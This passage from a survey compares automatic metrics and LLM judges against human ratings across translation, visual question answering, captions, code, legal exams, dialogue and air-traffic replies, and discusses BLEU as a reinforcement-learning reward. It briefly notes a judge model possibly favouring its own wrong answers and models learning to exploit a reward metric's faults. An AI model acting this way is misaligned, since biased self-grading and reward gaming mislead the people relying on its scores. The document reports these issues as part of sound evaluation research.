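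The choice of judge model also matters a good deal. In *Hy-MT3*'s table, the judge that ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, was below chrF at both the system and segment levels, by 0.09 on single segments. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the scorers built on language models clearly outperformed conventional metrics such as chrF. A more elaborate prompt mattered much less than the choice of model. The Hunyuan team's scorer, which has Gemini 3.6 Flash list each error with its type and severity before giving a score, was 0.008 above the plainer Gemini entry on single segments and 0.004 below it on systems.

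Newer open models may do better than Llama 3.3. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists the organisers' findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That would matter for cost. The entry described in Garland and Berger's *Pterodactyl* (2026) ran on the commercial GPT-5.4 and was meant to be as cheap as possible, but it still used 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens to score the test set once.

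## Answers to questions about text and about images

Lexical metrics are easier to use when the right answer is short. A paragraph has many good translations, but the question "What is the name of the main street in Kyiv?" has one answer, "Khreshchatyk". For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected 3,904 questions of this kind about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. About 28% of them concern a photograph, such as "Which Slovak cave is in the picture?". The researchers then compared seven automatic scorers with human ratings of models' answers.

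Native speakers, all university students, browsed Wikipedia in their own language for facts that at least 10,000 people in their country would know but few outsiders would. They wrote each question and its reference answer in both the local language and English. The research team checked every question and discarded 22%. Most reference answers are names or other short noun phrases, averaging about 20 characters in Czech and Slovak and just over 30 in Ukrainian.

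Five open models answered the text questions, and five multimodal models answered the questions about photographs. The best text model, Llama 3.3 70B, got between 46% and 59% right, depending on the country and language. The best multimodal model, Llama 4 Scout, got between 13% and 30% right.

Two native speakers rated each answer on four yes-or-no criteria. An answer was correct if it agreed with the reference, even with a minor error. The raters also judged whether it was entirely true, whether it kept to the question, and whether it was grammatical and in the right language. A criterion counted as met only if both raters said yes. Their agreement on correctness, measured by Cohen's κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), averaged 0.84, but for the Czech image questions it was only 0.65 in Czech and 0.58 in English.

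The raters needed 106 hours for about 19,600 answers and earned about €12 an hour, so two ratings of an answer cost less than 7 cents. That is far below the $5 per judgment in Saha and colleagues' example. Checking a name against a reference takes a person about ten seconds, so a team with outputs like these can afford many more human labels than a team that evaluates summaries.

### Ranking the models

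These are the system-level correlations with the human correctness ratings:

| Scorer | Text, Spearman | Text, Pearson | Images, Spearman | Images, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.733 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| chrF | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.550 | 0.670 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.761 | 0.842 |
| BERTScore | 0.817 | 0.857 | −0.267 | −0.108 |
| BLEURT | 0.883 | 0.931 | 0.817 | 0.892 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
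| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.950 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

BLEURT is a learned metric, and M-Prometheus is a judge model fine-tuned for judging in many languages. Each figure is the average of six correlations (three countries, each in the local language and in English), and each correlation is based on only five models. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers Spearman's ρ from 1 to 0.9, so the small differences in the table mean little.

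The Llama judge probably did even better on text than the table shows. Its ρ was 1.00 in five of the six cases and 0.70 for the Ukrainian questions in English. But the paper's automatic scores for the Ukrainian text questions are identical to the Czech ones, evidently because of a copying mistake. With the judge's Ukrainian scores from another table in the paper, the 0.70 becomes 1.00, which means the judge put the five models in the right order every time, for text and for images. The same Llama model did worse than chrF at rating translations in WMT's 2026 contest, where its task was much harder.

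Lexical metrics do well on the text questions because there are few ways to reword a name. An answer that contains "Khreshchatyk" is nearly always right, and a wrong answer usually names some other street and shares few letters with the reference. Some benchmarks use this to make fewer judge calls. On a dataset with one reference per question, *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) accepts any answer that contains the whole reference and calls a small judge model only for the rest. Grammatical endings can still prevent an exact match. The reference for the town where the carmaker Tatra is based is "V Kopřivnici" ("in Kopřivnice"). The answer "Kopřivnice" has no word in common with it, so BLEU gives no credit, while chrF gives credit for most of the letters. Dates are a problem for chrF, because the wrong answer "1621" gets partial credit for sharing three of its four characters with the reference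 "1620".

The lexical metrics agreed less with the human raters on the image questions. Most answers were wrong, so a model's average score depended largely on accidental overlap between its wrong answers and the references. On the Czech image questions, asked in Czech, the raters accepted 9.7% of the answers from Llama 3.2 Vision and 0.9% of those from Maya, but chrF gave Maya the higher score (11.6 against 9.1). When the raters also required good grammar and the right language, only 1.8% of the Llama model's answers passed. It probably gave many of its correct answers in English, which shares few letter sequences with the Czech references. If the human standard includes these requirements, chrF's ρ on images rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and the judge's falls from 1.00 to 0.92, since the judge was prompted to check only whether the answer is correct.

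BERTScore was misleading on some of the image questions. On the Czech ones in English, Llama 4 Scout had the most correct answers but the lowest BERTScore. This may be because a full sentence with the right name in it contains many words that match nothing in a one-word reference, so it can score lower than a wrong name on its own.

### Judging single answers

The gap between the judge and the lexical metrics is wider on single answers. Here Libovický and colleagues used the point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson's r when one variable is yes or no. The Llama judge reached 0.790 on text questions and 0.807 on image questions. ChrF reached 0.594 and 0.409, and ROUGE-L 0.477 and 0.370. In their discussion, they write that agreement drops on image questions for all the metrics, but their tables show no real drop for either judge model.

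The researchers also counted how often the Llama judge and the raters accepted the same answers. These are three of the 60 cases (ten models, each with questions about three countries in two languages), in per cent of answers:

| Answers | Both accept | Only people accept | Only the judge accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Czech text questions in Czech | 55 | 3 | 2 | 39 |
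| Llama 3.3 70B, Czech text questions in English | 49 | 4 | 11 | 37 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Ukrainian image questions in Ukrainian | 23 | 7 | 2 | 68 |

Across all five text models, the judge disagreed with the raters on about 5% of answers in the local languages and 14% in English. This is surprising because such models usually handle English best. Perhaps local names have more possible spellings in English.

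Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the five models under test. In English, it accepted about 18% of its own wrong answers and 11% of the other models'. This may be favouritism, but Llama 3.3 was also the strongest of the five, so its wrong answers may have been closer to the truth. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that multimodal judges of image captions favour some models' output too.

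The judge was too strict on image questions. It rejected 19% of the Llama 4 Scout answers that people had accepted, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 on text questions. This hardly affects how models rank, but a benchmark that published the judge's figures would understate how often the best model was right.

### A judge that never sees the picture

The Llama judge did all this without access to the photographs. Its prompt contained the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, and the judge had to reply "Yes" or "No". To mark an answer to "Which Slovak cave is in the picture?", it only had to compare two names, because the person who wrote the question had already identified the cave.

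Other benchmarks do the same. The judge in *Loud and Clear* (2026) marks answers about document pages from text alone. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, withholds the image for accuracy rather than cost, because a judge that sees it may rely on its own interpretation and overrule a correct reference answer.

But a text-only judge depends entirely on the reference. One of the Slovak questions is "What is in the picture?", and the reference is "Bryndzové halušky", a dish of dumplings with sheep's cheese. If a model names the dish and also mentions a glass of milk, the judge can't tell whether the milk is in the picture or the model invented it.

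Checking the judge's labels doesn't necessarily reveal such errors. For *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), one of the researchers looked at the images and accepted at least 99.6% of the judge's labels in every condition. But the researcher was checking whether the judge had correctly compared the answer with the written "visual truth", which did not establish that every visual truth was correct.

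### What an image adds to the price

A multimodal model converts an image into tokens, the units in which providers charge for text, and a larger image usually produces more of them. The price of a judge call is then

cost = (text tokens + image tokens) × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and an image takes up 1,000 tokens. (These are round numbers for illustration; actual prices and token counts vary by model.) A short prompt like the one in CUS-QA has about 100 tokens, and the verdict is one token:

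| | Input | Output | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100 × $0.000002 = $0.00020 | $0.00001 | $2.10 |
| With the image | 1,100 × $0.000002 = $0.00220 | $0.00001 | $22.10 |

The image makes the call more than ten times as expensive, but the ratio is much smaller with longer texts. If the judge reads 600 tokens of text and writes 200 tokens of reasoning, the image raises the price by about 60%, from $0.0032 to $0.0052.

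*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the price of using a judge that sees images. Its automatic benchmark has GPT-4o compare a model's descriptions of 600 photographs with those of three other models. One run of 1,800 comparisons costs $4, or about 0.2 cents each. People in the same project took an average of 142 seconds per comparison, so 1,800 comparisons would take them 71 hours.

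### Scoring descriptions of a picture

CUS-QA's questions mostly have one right answer, but a description of a photograph can be good in many ways. Researchers have long used two cheap metrics for such captions. CIDEr, which Vedantam and colleagues proposed in 2015, compares a caption with several human-written references. It represents each text as a list of its n-grams, weighted by how often they occur in the text and how rare they are in the references for other images. "Kitten" therefore counts for much more than "a". With gₙ for the weighted list of n-grams of length n, c for the caption and s₁, …, sₘ for the references:

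CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σ cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ))

CIDEr is the average of this for n from 1 to 4. CLIPScore, from 2021, needs no references. It relies on CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a matching caption similar vectors:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image vector, caption vector), 0)

Both metrics date from a time when captions were about ten words long. Cheng and colleagues tested them on detailed descriptions by 14 models and by people. Graduate students made 6,522 choices between two descriptions of the same photograph, with ties allowed. The table shows how often each scorer made the same choice, and the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the models and the human one:

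| Scorer | Sees the image | Needs a reference | Same choice | Model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Yes | No | 0.325 | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | No | Yes | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| METEOR | No | Yes | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Longer text wins | No | No | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| VDC-Score | No | Yes | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with reference | Yes | Yes | 0.627 | 0.943 |

CLIPScore and CIDEr tended to rank the better models lower, and choosing the longer description worked better than either. METEOR, a lexical metric that also matches synonyms and word stems, did much better but was biased towards certain models. Its estimate of a model's win rate was off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o. Two annotators made the same choice 68% of the time, so GPT-4o's agreement rate of 63% is not far below that of people.

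VDC-Score, a text-only method, turns the reference into questions and answers, and a language model checks the description against them. It ranked the models almost as well as GPT-4o did with the image, but its agreement with people on single comparisons was 7 percentage points lower. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this gap can't be attributed to the image alone. GPT-4o gained very little from a reference once it had the image. A team without references can therefore include the image, for a fraction of a cent per call, instead of paying people to write long descriptions.

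Short captions give a more favourable picture of CLIPScore, though partly because the test is easy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, compared 33 scorers on human ratings of short captions. About a quarter of the ratings in the three recent test sets are the lowest possible, mostly for captions that plainly belong to some other image. The researchers showed that Kendall's τ is a sum of two parts:

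τ = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × τ(rest)

The first part of τ depends on AUC, the probability that a scorer puts a randomly chosen better caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one. The second part measures how well the scorer orders the remaining captions, and the weights of the two parts depend only on the test set. On the Polaris test set, the first part supplies about 70% of the best scorer's τ, and a scorer hardly needs to use the image for this part. Comparing the caption's text with its closest reference was enough to pick out most of the obvious mismatches, with an AUC of 0.98.

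CLIPScore outperforms single-word BLEU (BLEU-1) on all three recent test sets when all captions are included. When the lowest-rated captions are removed, BLEU-1 outperforms CLIPScore on all three. CLIPScore can separate captions that match a picture from those that don't, but it is poor at distinguishing good captions from mediocre ones.

Three multimodal judges that received both the image and the references scored best on Polaris and on Spica, another of these sets. They were open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for many teams to run on their own hardware. Zhang and colleagues avoided ties by averaging the possible ratings from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each digit. Unlike the judges, the learned metric Pearl was trained on human caption ratings, and its training data included 68% of the Polaris test samples. When the researchers retrained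 it without the duplicates, its τ on Polaris fell from 61.3 to 57.6 (on a scale where 100 is perfect).

### When the judge should see the image

A judge model with a good reference doesn't need the image to grade short factual answers. The image is worth paying for when there is no reference, or when the output is a long description that could contain errors the reference doesn't cover. In those cases a text-only judge cannot reliably check the output, and leaving out the image saves only a fifth of a cent per call, which is small next to the cost of human ratings.

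A judge that is given the image may still not use it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5% on VL-RewardBench, a test set for multimodal judges. According to *MJ1* (2026), a judge that writes a long analysis before scoring attends less and less to the image as it writes. *MJ1* proposes having the judge describe the image first and check each claim against that description, which means paying for more output tokens.

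Judge models are least reliable when the output is visual. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with human scores on 24 text outputs and −0.26 on 24 visual ones. With so few outputs, the negative sign may be due to chance, but the true correlation is very unlikely to be as high as it was for text. A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the visual outputs much as Sonnet did (0.87), so the judges' agreement with each other was not evidence that either agreed with people. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 66.5% of image items, where chance would give about 50%. The outputs that the judge accepted and people rejected were usually edited pictures or videos that had strayed from the original. A team that evaluates generated or edited images should therefore keep using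 human raters.

For text outputs about images, a team can test how much the image helps the judge by running the judge with and without it on 300 outputs that people have already rated. For short answers, this costs less than a dollar at the prices assumed above.

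## Code, legal answers and dialogue: how the task decides which score agrees with people

The best scorer for computer code depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same scorers on three tasks: code translation (rewriting a program in another programming language), code generation (writing a function from a description) and code summarisation (briefly describing what code does). Running code against tests is a good check on whether it works, but someone has to write the tests and set up the software, and no test can check a summary.

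The researchers drew 50 problems per task and had three models, picked at random from twelve, answer each one. Two programmers then rated the 450 responses from 1 to 5 with the reference in front of them. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 for translation, 0.80 for generation and 0.74 for summaries. The judge models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, both from 2024, saw the problem and the response but not the reference. These are the Pearson correlations with the average human rating:

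| Scorer | Code translation | Code generation | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| ChrF++ | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o with BatchEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

ChrF++ extends chrF by also matching single words and two-word sequences. BatchEval has the judge score ten responses at a time over five rounds, which costs more and helped little.

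On code translation, the judge models agreed with the two programmers almost as much as the programmers agreed with each other, and the lexical metrics agreed with them far less. Wang and colleagues point out that the translating models mostly followed the original program statement by statement, while the reference often solved the same problem in a different way. A faithful translation could therefore have little code in common with the reference.

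The functions in the generation task came from real software projects, and the hard part was calling the project's other functions at the right point with the right arguments. A response that contains the same calls as the reference is probably good, and metrics that count matching words detect those calls. The judge models had only short descriptions of the other functions. DeepSeek's lead of 0.03 over METEOR is too small to be meaningful with 150 responses.

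On code summaries, the judge models did clearly worse than the lexical metrics. Many of the models writing the summaries explained the code step by step instead of saying what it does. One wrote several paragraphs about a method that goes through a directory and filters out some of its contents, which one sentence could have covered. The programmers gave this summary 2.75 on average, and GPT-4o gave it 5. ROUGE-L gives such a summary a low score because most of its words don't match any in the short reference. Having GPT-4o compare two summaries side by side didn't help. It was right 25% of the time, while guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would be right 33% of the time.

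Wang and colleagues also advise against pairwise comparison for code in general, because the judges' verdicts seemed to change when the two responses swapped places. But their figures are inconsistent. On translation, one method was right in 65% of comparisons, counted over both orders, yet supposedly kept its verdict in only 17% of pairs. When the verdict changes, at most one of the two can be right, so a method that kept only 17% of its verdicts could be right at most 59% of the time. Perhaps the researchers counted how often the judge named the same position twice, in which case a low figure would be a good sign.

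### An ensemble of prompts

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, got better results with SWE-Judge, which averages the scores from several prompts to a cheap model, GPT-4o mini. One prompt asks directly for a correctness score, either with or without the reference. The others have the model

- reconsider its first score and the reasons it gave,
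- decide whether the output is equivalent to the reference,
- write tests and work out whether the output would pass them, or
- list what makes the reference correct and look for the same properties in the output.

That makes six variants and 57 possible teams of two or more. For each dataset, the researchers tried every team on ten outputs with human scores and kept the one that agreed best. The Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

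| Outputs | Best lexical metric | GPT-4o mini, one plain prompt | SWE-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python answers to Stack Overflow questions | 0.55 (ChrF++) | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Code for cards in the game Hearthstone | 0.77 (METEOR) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Bug fixes | 0.48 (METEOR) | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Code summaries | 0.23 (ChrF++) | 0.37 | 0.42 |

On these summaries, the judge agreed with human ratings more closely than the lexical metrics did, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. A single plain prompt already gave most of this advantage, so the ensemble isn't the main reason. A more likely reason is the kind of human rating used. Annotators had rated conciseness, fluency and content separately, and Zhou and colleagues used only the content ratings. A long-winded summary can still cover the content well, so favouring long answers doesn't reduce a judge's agreement with those ratings. In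 the earlier study, programmers gave an overall rating, and they rated long-winded answers lower.

SWE-Judge still agreed poorly with individual annotators on summaries. Cohen's κ was 0.05, compared with 0.16 between two annotators. κ counts exact matches, so a judge that scores every summary one point too low can have a low κ and still rank the summaries reasonably well. On bug fixes, κ was 0.67 between SWE-Judge and annotators, and 0.60 between annotators.

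Much of the improvement came from using the ten human scores to pick a team. Averaging all six variants instead gave 0.36 on summaries, no better than the plain prompt, and 0.61 on bug fixes. Ten scores are very few for choosing among 57 teams, so a different ten might well lead to a worse choice.

### German law exams

German law students learn to write exam answers in a fixed form. They name the legal norm, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and then conclude. This form may make the answers suitable for lexical metrics, even though they run to a thousand words or more and experts disagree about the grades. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested several scorers on such answers in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law.

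For each of 15 cases they took three solutions: one that a person had written unaided, one that a person had written with AI help, and one from a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing where it came from. They used the same scheme as the judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, and both worked with a reference solution. These are the Pearson correlations with the reviewers' average grade, with the number of solutions in brackets where some scores were missing:

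| Scorer | All 45 | 30 by people | 15 by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.32 (22) | 0.53 (7) | −0.01 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 (22) | 0.87 (7) | 0.85 |
| Judge model | not reported | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Sentence embeddings turn each text into a single vector and compare the vectors. They did badly, perhaps because all solutions to a case are about the same thing. MoverScore, which also uses embeddings but compares the texts piece by piece, as BERTScore does, did best of all, so embeddings in general are not worse than word counts here. The fairest comparison is on the 15 model-written solutions, for which all these scorers have results.

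The judge was not clearly better than BLEU, even with a detailed grading scheme. Still, it tracked the reviewers' grades well, considering how much they differed. On human-written solutions, it was off by 10.8 points on average, while the highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were typically 24 points apart. The reliability of the reviewers' average was 0.84, so even a perfect scorer would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.92.

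Overlap could just be a proxy for length, because a solution that covers more of the legal issues is longer and shares more words with the reference. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlations weakened but did not disappear. Length also explains only part of the judge's scores in the main benchmark. Llama 4 wrote the shortest solutions to these 15 cases, about 690 words on average, and scored lowest. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,360 words and scored ten points lower than Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 1,420.

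They also checked whether the judge favored text that resembles the reference. For each solution, they subtracted the reviewers' grade from the judge's score and correlated the difference with each metric. The correlations were −0.54 for BLEU, −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.43 for METEOR, so the judge tended to score high-overlap solutions lower relative to the reviewers. Some of this would happen with any imperfect judge, because such a judge tends to score the worst solutions too high and the best too low, and here the best solutions overlap most with the reference. If the judge and the reviewers correlate at 0.75 and their scores are equally spread out, this effect alone produces a correlation of about −0.25 for BLEU. The rest may mean that the reviewers stuck more closely to the reference than the judge did.

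The data suggest that lexical overlap goes with better grades on this kind of exam, but 45 solutions are too few to show whether BLEU or the judge agrees better with people. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for BLEU's correlation of 0.70 runs from 0.51 to 0.82, and for the judge's 0.64 on 15 solutions it runs from 0.19 to 0.87. These intervals are too narrow, because the solutions come from only 15 cases. Nobody had hand-graded a larger set of almost 7,000 model solutions to published exams, but ROUGE (0.52) and BLEU (0.42) again correlated better than sentence embeddings (0.19), this time with the judge's scores.

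### Small talk with a persona

Casual conversation gave the opposite result. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) took 20 conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. Two versions of a dialogue system each wrote the next reply, which was scored against the original reply using BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 (a score for shared words). Two people then rated all three replies from 1 to 5 and ranked them. The replies were shuffled and unlabelled, so the raters did not use the original as a key.

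The ratings correlated at 0.08 with BLEU, 0.06 with ROUGE-L and 0.14 with F1, averaged over the two raters and the two systems. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.54 with each other, and at 0.44 on average with those of two judge models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the rankings, 1 is best, so a useful metric should correlate negatively. BLEU's correlation was −0.07, but ROUGE-L's was +0.06 and F1's was +0.04. For one rater and one system, ROUGE-L's correlation was +0.56, so that rater tended to prefer replies that shared less text with the original.

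With 20 conversations, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, and a single large value among dozens is weak evidence. Most of these figures would also fit a true correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 with the ratings. One of the two raters was Traum, a co-author of the paper. But Zhang and Traum cite several studies since 2016 that found similarly weak correlations in dialogue, where suitable replies can differ widely in wording. In one conversation, a speaker mentions having had a very tough mother. The other could express sympathy, ask about her or change the subject, and these replies would share almost no words.

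### Four things to check before choosing a scorer

Four features of a task explain much of these results, and a team can check all of them before paying for any scores.

**The number of acceptable answers** is the main problem in dialogue and code translation. Zhou and colleagues provide another example, using test results instead of human ratings. On introductory Python problems, METEOR's average correlation with passing the tests was 0.58. On competition problems, which programmers can often solve with different algorithms, it was 0.11. The plain judge prompt's correlation also fell, from 0.62 to 0.14, so the competition problems were harder to judge by either method. To check how much acceptable answers vary, a team can have two people independently write references for 20 items. If the two references for an item barely overlap, a good output won't overlap much with either.

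The law reviewers graded against the same reference the metric used, but the dialogue raters did not. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that some agreement between overlap and grades is expected when both depend on one reference solution. If that solution leaves out a valid argument, the metric and the reviewers may both undervalue it. A shared reference isn't enough by itself to produce agreement, because the programmers in the code translation task had one too, and no lexical metric got above 0.34.

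Lexical metrics are more useful when correctness depends on fixed terms, such as the statutes in a law exam answer, the calls in a software project's function, or the name of a street or cave. But those terms must determine most of the grade. *BenGER* also contains short legal questions that ask for a yes-or-no decision and a reason, and on these BLEU's correlation with the judge's score was only 0.13. The decision is worth 40 of the 100 points, but changing "yes" to "no" hardly changes the overlap with the reference.

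When outputs differ mainly in length and raters dislike long answers, a metric that compares the output with a short reference has an advantage over a judge model that doesn't penalize length. This happened with the code summaries. A team can check for it by plotting ratings against word counts for a few dozen outputs. If length explains most of the variation in ratings, stating the desired length in the judge's prompt may work better than switching to ROUGE-L.

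The translation results fit this too, since chrF did worst at WMT where the references were poor. But it is easy to find features that fit a handful of known results, so a task that wasn't used to choose them is a better test.

### A test on air traffic control

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller for a small plane touring San Francisco Bay. The pilot's lines came from the transcript of a real flight, and the real controller's replies were the references. Lexical metrics should benefit because call signs, runway numbers and radio frequencies are fixed terms and because the rater saw the real reply. But several different instructions can be right at the same moment, so lexical scores should correlate moderately with the rater's scores on single replies.

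ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings was about 0.5. Across the nine models' averages it was 0.93, which the researchers take as a reason to use ROUGE-L for ranking models. However, the three commercial models beat all six open ones on both ROUGE-L and the ratings. A metric that ranked the commercial models above the open ones, but ordered the models within each group at random, would reach a correlation of 0.68 on average.

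The ratings came from a judge model, GPT-5.5. It scored 4,500 replies, the 25 most similar to the real ones in each experimental setting. One expert also rated 180 of these replies, and the expert's ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.67. The expert could see the judge's scores while rating, which probably raised the agreement. The test is therefore weaker than one with independent human ratings.

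Single-word BLEU (BLEU-1) hardly differed between replies that the judge rated 1 and those it rated 4. The four features don't predict this, because ROUGE-L uses the same references, but the two scores differ in their formulas. BLEU-1 ignores word order, and its brevity penalty is severe when a reply is much shorter than the reference, as a correct instruction often is. Punctuation also seems to have affected BLEU-1. One reply that differed from the real one only by a comma and a capital letter scored 1.00 on ROUGE-L and 0.88 on BLEU-1, which is the result of treating "Tower," and "tower" as different words.

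Late in the flight, the pilot has clearance for the runway and tells the tower that the plane will make a full stop. It is still in the air. The table shows three models' replies at that point (the overlap scores in the first row are calculated from the published texts):

| Reply | Judge | Expert | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the plane to land | 5 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Tells it to taxi to the run-up area | 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
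| Sends it to a ground frequency that the model invented | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

BLEU-1 ranks the correct reply last of the three, and ROUGE-L ranks it second, below an instruction to taxi that makes no sense in the air. All three replies contain the call sign, which accounts for most of the overlap. The models generally handled such conventions well, scoring 4.1 out of 5 for call signs, but they scored only 2.1 for operational correctness. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend using ROUGE-L to choose between models, a judge model to screen replies, and people to review the cases where the scores disagree. Since ROUGE-L and the judge can both be wrong about the same reply, a team whose outputs affect safety should also have an expert check some of the replies that both scored highly.

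## Developing a model against a cheap metric: BLEU as a training reward

The cases so far involved scoring finished outputs. A developer can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce higher-scoring outputs. This is a harder test for a metric, because the model may learn to exploit the metric's faults. For general chat, developers usually take the reward from a reward model, a metric trained on large numbers of human preferences. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU instead in *BLEUBERI*.

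### How often BLEU agreed with people

The researchers first tested BLEU on 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users had picked the better answer in each pair. The data contain no reference answers, so the researchers used references written by other language models. They then compared the users' picks with the answers that had the higher BLEU scores.

| Scorer | Same choice as the user |
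|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. With 889 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references was close to the reward models.

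Agreement rose with the number of references, but the quality of the references changed too. The two-reference set used Gemini and DeepSeek, and a Claude reference was added only as the fourth. One Claude reference alone gave almost as much agreement as all five references together.

Gemini's references probably did worse because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement fell as this difference in length grew (correlation −0.78). BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different.

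### Training with GRPO

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 requests from Tulu 3, a public collection that comes with reference answers. People wrote 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers ran the untrained model on every request and kept for training the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

They then trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step, the model writes a group of G answers to the same request, here eight, and BLEU gives each answer a reward r. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

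Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers get BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.24. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.054, so the advantages are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the others less likely. Let qᵢ be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises

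average of min(qᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(qᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

The clip function keeps qᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit, so a single group can't change the model much. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving, though some teams set β to zero.

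Only differences between answers to the same request affect the update, so it does no harm that even good free-form answers have low BLEU scores. But when all eight answers are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies accidental differences in BLEU until they count as much as real differences in quality.

BLEU is up to 48 times faster to compute than the smaller reward model's score, but one training run scores only 40,000 answers. At the speeds in the paper, that takes about half a minute with BLEU and 26 minutes with the reward model. BLEU would save much more on a task with no suitable reward model, where a team would have to collect preferences to train one.

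### Results on four benchmarks

The researchers tested the trained models on MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard and WildBench, all sets of general requests. GPT-4.1 mini, which had no part in the training, judged the answers. These are the averages over the four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, a first round of fine-tuning) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
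| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| The developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward clearly improved all three models. With the larger Qwen model, BLEU trailed the reward model by 6 points on MT-Bench and was within 1 point of it on the other three benchmarks. The reward model did better on all four benchmarks with the smaller Qwen model, and BLEU did better on three of the four with Llama.

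Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the references word for word. When run for as many steps as GRPO, it did better than GRPO with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, a team that already has references should probably try supervised fine-tuning first, because it doesn't require the model to write eight answers to every request.

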